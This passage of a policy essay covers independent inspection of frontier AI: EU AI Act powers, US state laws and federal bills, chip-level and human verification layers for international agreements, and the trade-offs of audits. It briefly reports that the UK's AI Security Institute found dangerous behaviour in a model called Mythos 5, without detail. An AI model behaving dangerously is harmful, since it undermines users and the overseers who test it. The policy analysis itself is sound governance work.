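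A regulator could copy most of this for AI by charging the companies a levy and assigning the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because very few groups can audit a leading model. Repeat measurements would also be less conclusive, since two competent teams can test the same model in different ways and get different results that are both correct.

In February 2026 Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, held a workshop in Paris on building a market for private verifiers. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* calls this an "outcomes and market-based approach", in which the verifiers check results instead of prescribing methods. Competition might produce better tests. But if the companies choose their verifiers, it might equally reward the least thorough ones, so the regulator would have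 to check the verifiers too.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission something close to a right of inspection. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents don't show whether it complies with the law, or if the Commission wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission does not have to send anyone to the company's offices, and the article doesn't specify whether its experts could examine the weights.

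The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include refusing access. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, and an *R* of that size in the formula above would outweigh most embarrassments.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a company can comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires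 a company to let inspectors in. Illinois has also enacted a law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Disclosure laws can still make inspections more attractive. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company might want an outsider to check its statements before publishing them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect how other governments regulate AI.

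At the federal level, companies have made promises and members of Congress have written bills, but nothing yet compels an inspection:

| Measure | Who would inspect | Power over a model's release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor that the company hires | None | Voluntary; signed on 29 September |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block it | Discussion draft |
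| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government would have to approve it first | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff; not law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan; not law |

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The outside auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work, a narrower job than judging whether its models are safe. Stan reports that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until 31 December to hire an auditor and until 31 January to put minimum internal standards in place. An auditor hired on time may have to wait a month for some of the standards it will check. The accord sets no date by which the audits must end.

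Campaigners want Congress to go further. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to putting a permanent visiting team inside each company. Its evaluators would test models before the company released them and before its own staff used them, which matters because a model can do damage inside a laboratory months before any customer sees it. The sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". The sponsors released the draft text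 on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but point out that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary, however, would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

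Congress has nevertheless moved quickly towards stricter rules. In June a bipartisan draft proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act followed in July. It included independent audits and requirements that varied with the developer's size, but it too set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

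Anthropic's draft, however, would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible. The threshold also affects inspections, because a company has less reason to cooperate with inspectors if almost nothing they find could delay its product.

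### Agreements between states

A state may be willing to limit its AI development only if its rivals do the same. Each might prefer that they all hold back, but still race for fear of holding back alone. Inspections can remove that fear if they detect cheating before it gives the cheater a decisive lead. If six months of secret training would be enough to gain that lead, annual inspections would be too infrequent.

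Arranging an inspection of an AI laboratory is harder than arranging the Moscow visit, where the hosts wanted to reveal their result. The joint US-Soviet nuclear measurements of 1988 are a closer precedent, since both governments wanted to save a treaty and resolve a specific technical doubt. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that states could reduce the danger of an AI arms race with "trusted, visible, and confidential" ways of checking claims. CADE's summary of that brief, *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, lists things to verify: how a model was trained, what it can do, and whether its safety tests were done properly.

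*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks for work that uses thousands of advanced chips:

- One layer is built into the chips, which would produce signed records of the work they had done.
- Two use separate devices attached to the chips or their surroundings. A network tap could record the data passing between machines so that inspectors could later repeat part of the work. A sensor could measure electricity use and reveal that a supposedly idle cluster was running at full power.
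- Three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.

The layers are meant to fail independently. If each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only one time in 64. But a government that frightened its engineers into silence might defeat all three human layers at once, raising the chance of a miss to one in eight even if the other three worked as planned. Much of the equipment also has yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

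*Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still finds workable ways to verify some agreements, but it says detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons face severe political challenges. A data centre is hard to hide because it is large, stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity. An army would be far less willing to let foreigners examine its drones, and it could change their software after the inspectors left.

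The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an international inspectorate. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each of its methods to see which might work for AI. The agency's inspectors spend much of their effort accounting for uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and cannot be copied. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, but counting AI model weights would be pointless because someone can copy them without removing the original. The IAEA's standard agreements also let a state refuse particular inspectors, which makes states more willing to sign but can slow inspections.

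Britain is trying to get independent checks onto the international agenda. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The others concern human control, openness about risks and incidents, and beneficial use. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

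The compact is still only a proposal, and the announcement leaves open who would choose the experts, what they could see and what would happen if they found a problem. Burnham also offered AISI's help to companies and to other countries. Britain, like Culham in 1969, would gain from showing that its testers are good, whatever they find. American companies may accept them for the same reason they have before. China would have to decide whether to admit inspectors from a close American ally. The Soviet Union did so in 1969, when it had a result it wanted the West to believe.

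### Cost, delay and false reassurance

Fees give the largest companies little reason to refuse inspection. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and a $1 million audit would be about 0.01 per cent of that. Fees matter more to small developers, which is a good argument for rules that vary with a developer's size. For developers of every size, the scarcest resource is probably the time of the few engineers who understand the system well enough to answer an inspector's questions.

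Delay is a more serious drawback. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI is to last four months, and a company that had to hold back a finished model for that long could lose its lead. Inspectors who work inside the company during development can do much of their testing before the model is finished. A fault found in the last week would still delay the release, but inspection is meant to cause a delay in that case. If the company instead releases the model on schedule, the report may come out after customers have moved on to the next one.

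Companies and states also worry that inspectors will leak secrets. Supervised rooms and secure enclaves reduce this risk but don't remove it. But hosts can use secrecy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny, so a fair rule would let them withhold certain details but require the inspectors to publish which claims they could not check as a result.

The hardest objection is that an inspection may make people trust a model that doesn't deserve it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, says the plan's third-party audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". A mandatory audit without an adequate method could be worse than none if it gave a company a certificate to show customers, insurers and courts.

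One reply is that inspectors can already find faults, even though they can't certify that none remain. AISI found dangerous behaviour when it tested Mythos 5, although there was no agreed measure of safety. A law could require companies to admit inspectors and report what the inspectors find, and forbid them to advertise the result as proof that a model is safe. Regulators could later add pass marks for the properties that inspectors had learned to measure.
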